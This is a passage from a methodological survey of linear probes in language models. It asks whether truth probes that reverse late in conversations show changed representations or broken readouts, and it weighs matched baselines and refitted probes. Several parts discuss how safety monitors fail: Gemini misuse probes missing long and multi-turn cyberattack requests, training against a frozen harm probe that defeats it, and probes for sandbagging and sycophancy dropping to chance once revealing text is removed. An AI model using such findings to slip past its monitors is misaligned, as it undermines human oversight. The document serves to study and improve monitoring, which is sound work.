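averaged over the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. On its own it would accept 0.5 for both, so the second term rewards a direction that pushes one of them towards 0.

Lampinen and colleagues ran CCS 100 times at Gemma's middle layer and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly. In an empty context, these directions mostly did better than chance on the topic questions too. After the conversations, they were often at or below chance on the topic questions, as the supervised probe had been, but they often fell below chance on the generic questions as well. The supervised result is interesting because that probe still classified generic questions correctly after the conversations. Since CCS had stopped working by that standard,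 its reversals on consciousness and chakras add little.

This seems to contradict the original work, in which CCS stayed accurate when Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A difference in method could account for some of the contrast. By default, Burns and colleagues fitted and tested CCS on the same dataset and prompts, whereas Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction in one context and applied it in another.

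The scoring also differs. CCS doesn't identify which end of its direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on each test set and took the higher accuracy. A direction that had reversed completely would have scored as well as one that had not moved. Their result shows that the answers were still separable under misleading prompts, but it doesn't show whether a fixed direction keeps its sign.

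### From a reversed score to a changed representation

The argument that the conversation changed Gemma's representation of its topic can be set out in steps:

1. In an empty context, the probe ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, on generic questions and on the topic.
2. After the conversation, it still does so on generic questions.
3. After the conversation, it ranks incorrect answers higher on the topic.
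4. A probe that measures factuality on generic questions in a given context also measures it on the topic in that context.
5. The model has therefore come to represent the incorrect answers on the topic as factual.

The first three steps are measurements. Step 2 matters more than it may seem to, because truth probes often generalize poorly. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations ending on a lie, but poorly to longer formats in which the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed phrase at the end of every conversation significantly improved transfer. Without the generic questions, the same weakness could explain Lampinen and colleagues' reversal. The generic questions rule out several explanations. If the whole truth axis had reversed, the generic margin would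 have reversed too, and if the conversation had squeezed all true and false answers together, the generic margin would have shrunk.

Step 4 is an assumption that the experiments don't test. On generic questions, the true answer is still the one the conversation calls for. A probe that responds to both truth and fit with the conversation will therefore pass the check, and passing won't show how much the probe depends on each.

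Suppose the probe's score is the sum of two signals. One adds 2 to a true answer and subtracts 2 from a false one, and the other adds 1 to an answer that fits the model's current role and subtracts 1 from one that doesn't. On generic questions the signals agree, so a true answer scores 3 and a false one scores −3, a margin of 6. On opposite day they conflict, so the scores are 1 and −1 and the margin falls to 2. This probe would therefore still score true answers above false ones on the opposite-day training examples.

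If the conversation weakens the truth signal to 1 and strengthens the role signal to 2, the generic margin is still 2 × (1 + 2) = 6. On contested questions, where the false answer fits the role, the margin reverses to 2 × (1 − 2) = −2. The truth signal still favours the true answer on every question, so a probe that gave it more weight would classify all of them correctly.

Nobody knows whether anything like this happened in Gemma. The example shows only that the first three steps can hold while the conclusion fails. Jayabahu found two real probes that behave in a related way. Both were perfect on held-out examples where truth and the prescribed answer agreed, but they ranked the remaining examples in almost opposite orders. Truth probes might also track how coherent or likely a statement is, a possibility that *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises about its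 own probes. After forty turns in praise of chakras, a false answer about them is likely, so such a probe could score it as true.

The model's answers changed along with the probe scores, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. They do rule out an invalid readout as the only change, because the answers would then have stayed correct. But a changed representation would produce both the reversed scores and the wrong answers, and so would a change in behaviour combined with a probe that partly reads the expected answer. The margins on individual questions could help. If 8 of 22 consciousness questions still received correct answers, negative margins on those 8 would mean that the probe was not just following the output.

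The more direct test would be to refit the probe on generic questions asked late in the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues did not do this in the main experiments or the appendices. They trained all their supervised probes on data from empty contexts and opposite day. The steady generic margin shows that the old direction still works for generic questions, but other directions might work equally well for those questions and classify answers about consciousness or chakras differently.

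### Role play, and what it leaves open

Lampinen and colleagues interpret their results as role play, an idea from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds. They describe a chatbot as playing a character, like a performer in improvised theatre. The opening prompt sketches the character, and the conversation then extends or overwrites it. In their example, a game of twenty questions, the chatbot is asked to think of an object but does not settle on one. If the player gives up and regenerates the final reply, the chatbot may name a different object that is equally consistent with all its earlier answers. On this view, it makes little sense to speak literally of a chatbot's beliefs. Shanahan and Singler had already suggested reading the Claude conversation this way, as a character discussing its consciousness, though they took no firm position.

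On this proposal, Gemma's representations reorganize to fit whatever role it is currently playing. The argument between two models is the best evidence for this, because the verdict changes whenever the speaker does, which is not much like holding a belief. The partial recovery after the self-critique also supports the proposal, though the doubt about the weakened readout applies to it.

The proposal goes beyond the theory it is based on. Shanahan and colleagues offered role play as a vocabulary for describing behaviour and explicitly declined to say whether characters are represented inside the model. A performer can speak a false line while keeping track of the facts, and a model might do the same. Role play alone therefore does not predict that a factuality direction will reverse. It would also be consistent with the model's information about the facts staying intact and the probe having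 tracked the role being played.

The paper's discussion contains both readings. Lampinen and colleagues write that information represented as non-factual in an empty context can be represented as factual in a conversation. They also urge caution about construct validity (whether a measure captures the concept it is named after), warning that a direction that tracks factuality in some contexts may not have that meaning in all of them. These remarks are in tension, because if the direction no longer means factuality late in a conversation, a high score there does not show that the model represents the answer as factual.

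The researchers acknowledge other limits. They tested only a few conversations, because each needed its own suitable set of questions, and they studied a narrow range of concepts. They can't rule out that asking a test question changes the role the model is playing and so affects the result, and they did not establish the mechanism behind the reversals. They also took their scores from a word after the answer, so there is no straightforward way to test whether the activations they measured helped produce that answer. In a separate experiment, they steered activations before the answer and found opposite effects at different points in the chakras conversation, but they used a different direction, so this does not resolve whether the measured activations affected the answers.

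## Whether the change comes from content, length or reading position

A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so if its activations over "No" differ between turn 1 and turn 40, the preceding text must be the cause. It is hard to tell which feature of the text is responsible because most of them change together. Each turn adds tokens and another of the model's own replies to the context. The topic narrows to whatever the user keeps returning to, and statements that conflict with the answer the researcher counts as correct accumulate. In the feelings conversation, the context contains no claims about the model's inner life at turn 1 but may contain dozens by turn 40, many of them in the model's own replies.

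The reading position can change too. A probe fitted on the last token of a short statement may later read the last token of a dialogue in which the statement came several turns earlier.

If forty turns about gardening lower the probe's score for "No" as much as forty turns about feelings do, the conversation has hardly changed how the model represents feelings in particular, and the probe has probably stopped working in long contexts. If only the turns about feelings lower the score, the representation may plausibly have changed, though a probe can also fail on one kind of content.

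### Four baselines

| Baseline | What the researcher does | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | Replaces the forty turns with irrelevant text of equal token length | Readout failure from length alone, if the score holds | Which part of the content lowers the score, and whether it affects the representation or the readout |
| Neutralised replies | Keeps the user's messages but replaces each model reply with a bland one of equal length | The user's messages as a sufficient cause, if the score holds | Whether the replies matter for what they claim or for the role they establish |
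| Moved content | Places the same exchange early or late in an otherwise neutral dialogue of fixed length | Distance from the question, if both placements give the same score | Why the content matters |
| Same offset | Asks the same question in the same words and reads the same token of the answer | Differences in the wording next to the reading | The effect of all earlier text, including its length |

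With neutral filler, a researcher can split a fall into two parts. In the feelings example the margin was 5 at turn 1 and −2 at turn 40. Suppose it is 4 after filler as long as the forty turns. Then

(5 − (−2)) = (5 − 4) + (4 − (−2))

so length accounts for 1 of the 7 points and content for 6. The sum always works out, but reading it this way assumes that length costs the same whatever the text is about. The researcher should compare the midpoints in the same way.

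If content turns out to be the cause, none of the four baselines distinguishes a changed representation from an invalid readout. They narrow down what we then have to explain by refitting the probe.

### Length against competing statements

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, ran the neutral-filler comparison on a simple memory task. Each text contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a request for the code. Liu kept the text's length and the statement's position the same and varied the surrounding text. The neutral text consisted of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing text consisted of statements in the same form, each giving a code for a noun drawn at random from a list of 51.

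A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters found the code 96% to 100% of the time with 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, but only 11% to 21% of the time with competing text of the same length. Most of the drop came from statements that gave the river a different code. In texts of 2,048 tokens, one such statement cut the probability of the correct code to about a quarter of its value in a short text, and more of them cut it further. Statements about other nouns made little difference.

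The average number of rivals grew with text length, from 0.8 at 512 tokens to 50.5 at 32,768. Anyone who tested only the competing text would have seen performance fall with length and might well have blamed length. Real conversations have the same problem, since a longer talk about feelings contains more claims about them.

Liu explains the result through attention. The share of attention that a statement receives is

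*a* = *e*ˢ / (*e*ˢ + Σ *e*ˢʲ)

where *s* is the statement's attention score and the *s*ⱼ are the scores of everything else. If the statement scores 10 and each filler token scores 0, a thousand filler tokens still leave it 96% of the attention. One rival that also scores 10 brings it down to about half. Up to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, and the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. This is a correlation, because Liu did not alter the attention directly.

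The evidence against length as the cause is narrower than the title suggests. Only the Qwen model received up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, and all five models in the main experiment had 3 billion parameters or fewer. One of those five, OLMo 2, fell to 91% with only 2,048 tokens of neutral text. The task also requires the model to retrieve a fact from the context, whereas its original "No" about feelings comes from training, and a conversation might affect a trained answer differently.

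### What counts as neutral

The type of filler can change the result. On multiple-choice exam questions, the same Qwen model scored 59.1% without filler and 57.5% after about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, but 36.0% after the same amount of blank space. Liu also tried hiding the filler from attention while keeping the position numbers of the remaining tokens. This method may not isolate the effect of length, even though the hidden filler can't compete for attention. At 32,000 tokens, it cut accuracy on the code task to about 50%, while the same filler left visible had almost no effect. Liu suggests that hiding the text creates long gaps in position that don't occur in training.

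An effect of repetitive text can be mistaken for an effect of length. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) reported that an AI agent's answers to different test questions became more similar as its context grew from about 4,000 to 259,000 tokens. A note added in revision attributes the change to repetitive padding in the context and withdraws the result as evidence about length.

Meaningless filler also differs from a conversation in ways the researcher may not intend. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a real programming session with placeholder text of the same number of characters and turns. After each, 23 models answered personal questions, such as which programming language they liked best. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant style. In 17 of the 23 models, the average grade was at least 0.30 lower after the real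 session than after the placeholder text.

Given the filler result, length and the number of turns are poor explanations for that difference. But shuffled and unrelated sessions changed the answers about as much as the original one did, so Ding and colleagues do not attribute the effect to what happened in any particular session. If filler had been their only control, they could easily have attributed it to the original session's content. In the feelings example, a researcher would need forty real turns about gardening as a control, as well as forty turns of filler.

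### The model's own replies

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. The model received a task, such as a maths problem or a database query, in pieces over several turns. The researchers then replayed the user's messages unchanged, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. In a second version, they repeated "Acknowledged" to match the word count of each original reply.

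On the 264 conversations with results for every version, the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.069 with the short replacements and by 0.068 with the length-matched ones. Removing the replies' content therefore raised the score, and shortening the history as well made no measurable difference. The 95% interval for the difference between the two kinds of replacement is −0.039 to 0.035, so length could still have an effect half as large as that of content.

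The model might also have done better simply because it had a second attempt. To check this, Li and colleagues regenerated the final answer with the history unchanged in 40 conversations with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both kinds of replacement beat this control, by 0.358 and 0.367. They chose conversations that had gone badly, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about typical ones.

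The lengths matched only roughly, because the researchers counted words separated by spaces, and a later check on the Qwen conversations found substantial differences in token counts. The average also combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. With length-matched replacements, tasks that required the model to call software functions gained 0.260, while descriptions of tables lost 0.022. In the full set of 2,973 conversations, where Li and colleagues used only the short replacements, programming tasks lost 0.133, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code.

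For a question about feelings, this baseline would show whether the model's own claims are needed for the score to fall. If "No" kept its score after forty of the user's messages, each answered with "Acknowledged", those messages alone would not be enough to lower it. But replacing the model's replies also removes the character they had established, so the test could not distinguish a changed belief from role play.

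### Earlier verdicts and where they stand

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether earlier verdicts affect the next one. Models answered questions such as "Is this code production-ready?", either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 similar questions with their answers. Even the neutral condition consisted of verdicts, half "yes" and half "no". As a control, Temkit replaced fifty of these turns with factual exchanges, such as one about the capital of France, and tested two models on 21 pieces of code.

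| Model | Change in share of "no" after 50 balanced verdicts | After 50 factual exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.18 |

Temkit describes these as shifts towards "no", but under the paper's formula a negative number means a shift away from "no". Without any history, Nano gave "Yes" an average probability of only 0.13 on these items, so "no" could not have risen by 30 points. Whichever direction is correct, fifty factual exchanges moved the answers much less than fifty verdicts did, and Nano's shift of 0.05 was not statistically significant.

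The two kinds of history have the same number of turns but probably not the same number of tokens, since a question about a capital city is shorter than a piece of code. Length is still an unlikely explanation, because 5 and 50 turns of verdicts produced the same average shift across twelve models, although Llama's probabilities for its first word kept changing between 5 and 50 turns. The factual exchanges lack "yes" and "no" answers, so either the judging or the repetition of those two words could be responsible for the shift. The difference would matter for a probe scored at the word "Yes" or "No".

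Temkit also varied position by placing five turns with mostly "no" verdicts at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end, or at intervals throughout. The average changes for the same two models were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38 respectively. Temkit concludes that position is irrelevant, but the five turns may have had no effect of their own in any position. Balanced verdicts filled the other 45 turns, and fifty balanced verdicts alone gave an average change of about −0.38. Filling those 45 turns with the factual exchanges would have made a better test.

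Li and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence on distance. In 237 conversations that had gone badly, they replaced one earlier reply at a time. The effect on the final score had almost no correlation with the replaced reply's distance from the last message (−0.005). These conversations had only about six earlier replies each, so the result may not hold over forty turns.

### What the same designs would add with a probe

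These results all concern models' answers. Neutral text can leave the answers unchanged and still disrupt a probe, because the later layers may still work after a change in the activations that makes the probe's fixed *w* and *b* inaccurate. When competing statements change the answer, the correct one may still be decodable from the model's activations.

To test this, a researcher would replay each version of the conversation, add the same question with supplied answers, and record the margin, midpoint and spread. If the score fell after filler while the model's own answers stayed correct, that would suggest a problem with the readout. If it fell only after the contested content, a changed representation would remain a possible explanation. Applying the probe to fixed text also avoids the noise that comes from generating new replies. When Li and colleagues reran 60 of their single replacements,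 only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times, even with the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable.

*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) comes closest to such a test, though it used prompts adapted to a task instead of dialogues. The researchers added padding as long as the adapted prompts but without their useful content. The padding alone changed the activations, made probes transfer less well, and lowered task performance. In the early layers, most of the movement was the same for every example, like the shift in the worked example. In later layers, the activations also moved differently for each example, which changing the offset would not correct. A lower probe score after a long conversation therefore can't be attributed to the conversation's content without comparing it with the score after padding.

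Li and colleagues measured the Qwen model's activations at the end of each user message after a changed reply. When the replacement improved the final answer, the activations had moved slightly further from their original values than when it made no difference. But they measured the change in the angle of the whole activation, and most of that change could be at right angles to any given probe's direction, where it would not affect the probe's score. Lampinen and colleagues read a probe after different kinds of content, but their explicit stories differed from their conversations in several ways.

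### Scores pooled over a long input

Length can lower a score without any change in the relevant activations, as Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini show. Kramár and colleagues hid requests for help with cyberattacks in large collections of code, placing each one before the code, after it or just before the last part. They made harmless long prompts in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. All but one of the probes below were trained only on shorter inputs.

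| Probe | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average over 10-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
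| Highest single tokens, 20 detectors | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 82.1% |

Averaging scores across tokens is enough to explain the linear probe's failure. Suppose a request of 100 tokens scores 10 at each token, and each token of ordinary code scores −1. The request alone averages 10, but a 900,000-token prompt containing it and the code averages about −1. Code that comes after the request cannot change the request's activations, yet the probe missed nearly all the long attacks with that order, as it did nearly all the long attacks overall.

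The attention-weighted probe learns which tokens to emphasize, but its weights must add up to 1, so the request competes with the code for weight, much as Liu's statement competed with its rivals. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes this kind of weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. This prevents the dilution but increases the risk of false alarms, because a longer text contains more harmless windows that might score highly. If each of 900,000 windows independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of a false alarm would be 59%. The selected probe's false alarm rate was only 1.2%, but one of the probes that use the highest-scoring single tokens raised false alarms on 82.1% of the long harmless prompts.

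Training on long inputs nearly eliminated the misses on long attacks but still left 29.3% of the multi-turn attacks undetected, so something other than length makes the multi-turn attacks difficult. These conversations begin harmlessly and become malicious over several turns, and all the probes had trained on examples of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% of the same conversations when asked to classify them.

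The pooling problem affects a score averaged over a whole dialogue, but not one read at the single word "No". Before attributing a fall in an averaged score to the model, the researcher should check whether filler text produces a similar fall.

### Keeping the reading position fixed

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens found that their truth probes transferred poorly to longer conversations. The probes always read the last token of the text. In the short conversations that token ended the true or false statement, but in the longer ones small talk followed the statement, so the probes read a token that came after it. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens had centred the activations for each format and topic, which removes any uniform shift, so such a shift could not explain the failure.

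Transfer improved when every conversation, in both training and testing, ended with the same phrase, an instruction to look for truths and lies. A control phrase, an instruction to count letters, also helped, though less. Part of the benefit therefore came from reading the probe after the same words in every conversation, and the rest presumably came from directing the model back to the statement.

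The fixed phrase asks the model to look for lies, so a probe read after it may pick up the model's answer to that request, which the conversation might not otherwise have produced. Added questions can disturb other probe scores too, as Martorell and Bianchi found with their rating question. The letter-counting phrase is less suggestive and might be better for measuring a fall in the score.

Lampinen and colleagues always read the score at the answer to a question they had just asked, so small talk between the statement and the reading cannot explain their reversals. But the number of tokens before the question still grew, so taking the reading at the same place in the last turn does not make turn 40 equivalent to turn 1.

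Turn 1 may be an unusual baseline, since it is the only turn with no earlier reply in the context. In Martorell and Bianchi's conversations, leaving out turn 1 reduces the fall in the wellbeing score from 0.63 to 0.17 standard deviations, and the fall in focus from 0.33 to 0.04, which is not significant. Most of the fall came at the second turn, when the conversation was still short, and a steady effect of length would not produce this pattern. Researchers should therefore also report the change from turn 2.

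Position can also mislead a researcher who trains one probe on answers from several turns. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of items from turns 1 and 40, and 90% of the turn 1 items are positive but only 30% of the turn 40 items are. A probe that detected only the turn would have an AUROC of 0.81. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control for the same problem in probes applied to successive steps of a model's reasoning. The researchers shuffled the labels among items at the same position and trained a second probe on them. This probe could learn only how common each label was at each position, so they subtracted its AUROC from that of the real probe. The difference reflects the real probe's ability to tell apart items at the same position.

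### Matched behaviour in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have found that a representation can seem unstable when they compare unlike conditions. Liberti, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *A stable hippocampal code in freely flying bats*, recorded neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. In two bats, the neurons seemed to respond to different places when the lights went off, but the bats had also changed their routes. When the researchers compared only flights along the same routes, the responses were as stable between light and dark as within either condition. Across days, a small decline in stability remained in the full group of seven bats, and it was correlated with variation in the flights. Matching conditions does not always remove drift. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) reports that in mice running through a tightly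 controlled virtual environment, differences in surroundings or behaviour had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, markedly reduced drift in mice by inhibiting cells that feed into the region they recorded, so at least some drift depends on the brain's own circuits. In a language model with fixed weights, the same tokens give the same activations, so representations cannot drift between identical inputs. The bat study is therefore the closer parallel, and it suggests matching the text as closely as possible before calling a probed representation unstable.

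## Comparing a fixed probe with one refitted late in the dialogue

Matched baselines can link a fall in the score to the content of a conversation, but they can't show whether that content changed the model's representation or made the probe's readout invalid. A researcher can distinguish the two by fitting a second probe late in the dialogue and testing both probes early and late in the dialogue, which gives four scores.

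| | Tested early | Tested late |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted early | How well the probe worked originally | The fixed probe, whose score fell |
| Probe fitted late | Whether the late direction already worked at the start | The refitted probe, which shows whether the classes are still separable |

The late probe's score on early text is the easiest to leave out, but it can separate two explanations for why the fixed probe fails late in the dialogue while the refitted one succeeds. One is that the truth axis has turned, in which case the late direction should do as badly on early text as the early direction does on late text. In the worked example, an 80° rotation gives 69.9% accuracy both ways. The other is that the early probe may be confounded, because every true answer at turn 1 was also the answer the situation called for. If the late training data include examples where the two conflict,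 the refitted probe has to rely on truth, and its direction should also work on early text. In that case the model had a usable truth direction from the start and the first probe missed it.

The table below gives the likely explanation for each pattern of AUROCs, assuming that the early probe did well on early text.

| Early probe, late text | Late probe, late text | Late probe, early text | Likely explanation |
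|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The direction still works, though the offset may not |
| Low | High | Low | The axis has turned, or each probe learned a cue specific to its own setting |
| Low | High | High | The early probe relied on something that held only early |
| Low | Low | High | The classes have moved together or some items have crossed, but the axis has not turned |
| Low | Low | Low | The separation is gone, or the late probe failed to find it |

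"Low" here means near 0.5. An AUROC near 0 would instead mean a reversal.

### Making the comparison fair

Many probes standardize each coordinate of an activation before scoring it, by subtracting the mean *m* of the training data and dividing by the standard deviation *d*:

*s* = Σ *w*ᵢ (*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)/*d*ᵢ + *b*

If a researcher recalculates *m* and *d* on late activations, the weights *w*ᵢ/*d*ᵢ and the effective offset change. The supposedly fixed probe is then partly refitted, and the drop in its score may look too small. The fixed probe should keep its scaler (the stored *m* and *d*) along with *w* and *b*. It should also keep its layer, because choosing the layer with the best late score similarly makes the drop look too small.

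All turns of a conversation belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. Turns 38 and 40 share nearly all their text, so a probe trained on one could pick up features of that conversation and give the other the same label. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a related problem with a control that was meant to score at chance. The control paired each probe reading with an activation from the next row of the dataset, and it scored above chance because neighbouring rows often came from the same document. Shifting by half the dataset brought it back to chance. When a researcher replays the same forty turns before every test statement, the risk is leakage between similar statements, so a statement and its paraphrases should stay on the same side of the split.

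The labels should not come from the model's own answers. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model argue over a decision for ten rounds and labelled each turn by whether one copy's choice matched the other's previous choice. They read the activation at the token where the model committed to an option. A probe trained on these labels is useful for studying agreement, but it can't show that an internal state stayed the same while the answer changed, because the label changes with the answer.

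Simhi and colleagues also fitted a separate probe at each turn. The probes' directions were most similar between neighbouring turns and grew more alike as the conversations went on. They conclude that the representation shifts systematically with turn number, but the comparison doesn't fully support this. Neighbouring turns come from largely the same conversations and share most of their text, so errors in estimating their directions would also be similar. Some estimates may have been poor, since turns were included with as few as five examples of each class. One model had no results after turn 4 because too few disagreements remained. Testing each turn's probe on new conversations at all the other turns would show whether the changes in direction affect accuracy.

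### Changing only the offset

Instead of refitting the whole probe, a researcher can keep its direction and choose a new offset from only a few labelled late examples. If this raises accuracy to the refitted probe's level, a shift in the probe's scores explains the failure. If accuracy recovers only partly, the direction has become worse too, or the classes have changed in some other way. The researcher has to judge the repair by accuracy or by the share of missed cases, because a new offset leaves the AUROC unchanged.

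*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes a failure of this kind during training.

In this 2026 paper, researchers fine-tuned a model against a frozen probe for harmful text. The average scores of harmful and harmless completions both fell, and the harmful average ended up on the harmless side of the threshold, but the two classes stayed separable. The researchers attribute the probe's failure to a translation of the activations across its fixed boundary. Probes they retrained during fine-tuning turned by up to about 90° from the original direction. If the old direction still separated the classes, as the translation account implies, a large angle between a fixed and a refitted probe does not show that the fixed direction has failed, because many directions can separate the same two classes and a retrained probe need not settle on the old one.

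### A test with underspecified tasks

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, compared fixed and refitted probes for underspecification, meaning that a task can't yet be completed because information is missing. They generated conversations in which a user reveals a task one piece at a time, in random order. In one, the task is to work out how much money a baker will raise by making 6 trays of 12 muffins, donating a quarter and selling the rest at $2 each. The label is "underspecified" until the user has given the last necessary fact and "answerable" from then on, whatever the model replies.

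The final set has 423 conversations and 1,661 turn-states. A turn-state is a conversation up to and including one user message. The tasks are arithmetic problems, short programs and sentences written from data. Eight members of the team checked the labels and found many conversations in which the labels marked unnecessary facts as necessary. After another language model made repairs, they dropped 81 of the original 504 conversations.

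The researchers fitted the fixed probes on single messages, such as maths problems with a missing quantity, passages that lack the answer to a question, and questions that nobody can answer. On new examples from the same datasets, these probes averaged AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98. They then applied the probes, with the scaler frozen, to the turn-states of four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In three of the four, the fixed probes scored 0.20 to 0.55 in the middle and late layers, where they had worked best on single messages. Refitted probes reached 0.925 to 0.935 on held-out conversations.

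| | Gemma 4 12B | Granite 4.1 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe, best layer | 0.845 | 0.789 | 0.774 | 0.784 |
| Refitted probe | 0.934 | 0.925 | 0.935 | 0.927 |
| Refitted probe, within single turns | 0.79–0.86 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.76–0.84 |
| Angle between directions | 58.7° | 81.2° | 56.7° | 73.9° |

The fixed probes mostly did best at the first or second layer, where Kamiński and colleagues think surface features of the text partly drive the score. The angle is between the multi-turn direction and the closest combination of the single-turn directions, so no individual single-turn direction is closer. But they measured it in raw coordinates. In a related comparison between kinds of unanswerable question, an apparent gap between directions was no longer significant in any model once they rescaled the coordinates to equalize the spread.

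This looks like the second row of the table of patterns, but the study does not report how well the refitted probes did on single messages. The data used to fit the fixed and refitted probes also differ in more than the number of turns, because a maths problem that will never be complete is a different case from a conversation in which the next fact is about to arrive. A cleaner test would fit the fixed probe on the same tasks as the refitted ones, with complete and incomplete versions written as single messages.

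A shift in probe scores between turns may explain the AUROCs below 0.5 more simply than a reversed concept. A shift leaves the AUROC unchanged only if it is the same for every item, and these items come from different turns. Suppose a probe scores an underspecified state one standard deviation above an answerable state at the same turn, but each extra turn raises every score by one standard deviation. An underspecified state at turn 2 then scores one standard deviation below an answerable state at turn 4, and the probe ranks such a pair correctly only 24% of the time. Within single turns, the fixed probes had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.79, all above chance, which fits this explanation, although the range may describe only their best layers. Giving each turn its own offset would have tested the explanation.

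### How much the text gives away

The refitted probes' success is also less impressive because a turn's position predicts answerability equally well. Late turns are mostly answerable, and position relative to the length of the conversation gives an AUROC of 0.934 by itself. To weaken this link, about a fifth of the conversations supplied all the necessary facts early, but it remained strong. Kamiński and colleagues therefore also compared only states from the same turn, where the refitted probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81. A text classifier that used only weighted word counts from the user's messages scored 0.79 on the same comparison.

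The main objection to relying on a refitted probe is that, when trained on labelled activations, it may learn to predict whether the task is complete from regularities in the text, even if the model never computes this itself. The model computes its activations from the text, so they can carry any regularity the text contains. The probe's success therefore shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that the model represents the concept as such or uses it.

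The models' behaviour gives no sign that they used this information well. Without a probe, they answered too early in 92% to 99% of the conversations. Kamiński and colleagues then had the refitted probe trigger a clarifying question whenever it detected missing information. Between 74% and 88% of these questions came at underspecified turns, compared with 54% to 58% when the same number of questions were placed at random. Yet final success improved significantly in only two of the four models and fell in one. Even when the true labels triggered the questions, success was at most 0.08 higher than with the probe. A refitted probe can therefore detect missing information well without showing much about how the model uses that information.

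The study is of limited relevance to long dialogues because its scripted conversations have only three to five turns. The models' own replies seem to contribute a little to the mismatch. Removing them raised the fixed probe's score for Granite from 0.789 to 0.829 and reduced the angle from 81.2° to 78.6°.

### Shuffled labels and text baselines

A label-shuffle control repeats the whole procedure with the training labels in random order. A probe trained this way should score about 0.5 on new examples. A higher score suggests a fault, such as parts of one conversation ending up in both the training and the test set. Kamiński and colleagues got 0.486 to 0.496 for the refitted probes, so such faults are unlikely. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the wording, so a score near 0.5 does not rule out that the refitted probe learned from the wording.

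In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed an earlier, more demanding form of this control for probes of grammar. In their control tasks, each word has the same random label throughout the training and test data. A flexible enough probe can memorize these labels and score well on a task that the model cannot have learned. The gap between the probe's scores on the real task and the control task indicates how much of its success might come from its own capacity to learn.

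To find out what the text gives away, a researcher needs a text baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing a probe's score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what simple features of the input already predict, and the ceiling is the best possible prediction from the full input. The share of the gap that the probe covers is

*U* = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this formula to accuracy and *R*², the share of variance that a prediction explains. Applying it to AUROCs is a rough extension, but if the floor is 0.79 and the ceiling is 1, Kamiński and colleagues' refitted probes close at most about a tenth of the gap within single turns.

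Garg re-examined several well-known probes in this way. One set predicts users' age, gender, education and economic status from a chatbot's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier using only short sequences of letters and words from the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations came from role-play written to reveal these attributes, and Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

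Truth probes do better against the text classifier, which was near chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. It reached 0.97 to 0.99 on two sets of number comparisons, where the wording reveals the answer. When Garg trained it on those two sets and tested it on Spanish translations, it scored 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. By the formula, the probes close 94% of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect score.

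The objection about text is therefore much weaker for the feelings example than for underspecification. The statements about capital cities used for refitting all follow the same forty turns, so the words in those turns cannot help predict the labels, and letter patterns should not reveal whether an unfamiliar city is a capital. The text classifier would still be worth running, because the choice of statements could accidentally leave a clue to the labels.

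Another option is to remove text that reveals the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that this filtering lowered the AUROC of probes for deliberate underperformance, sycophancy and bias by 8 to 38 points. In models trained to underperform without ever mentioning it, the probe's AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test.

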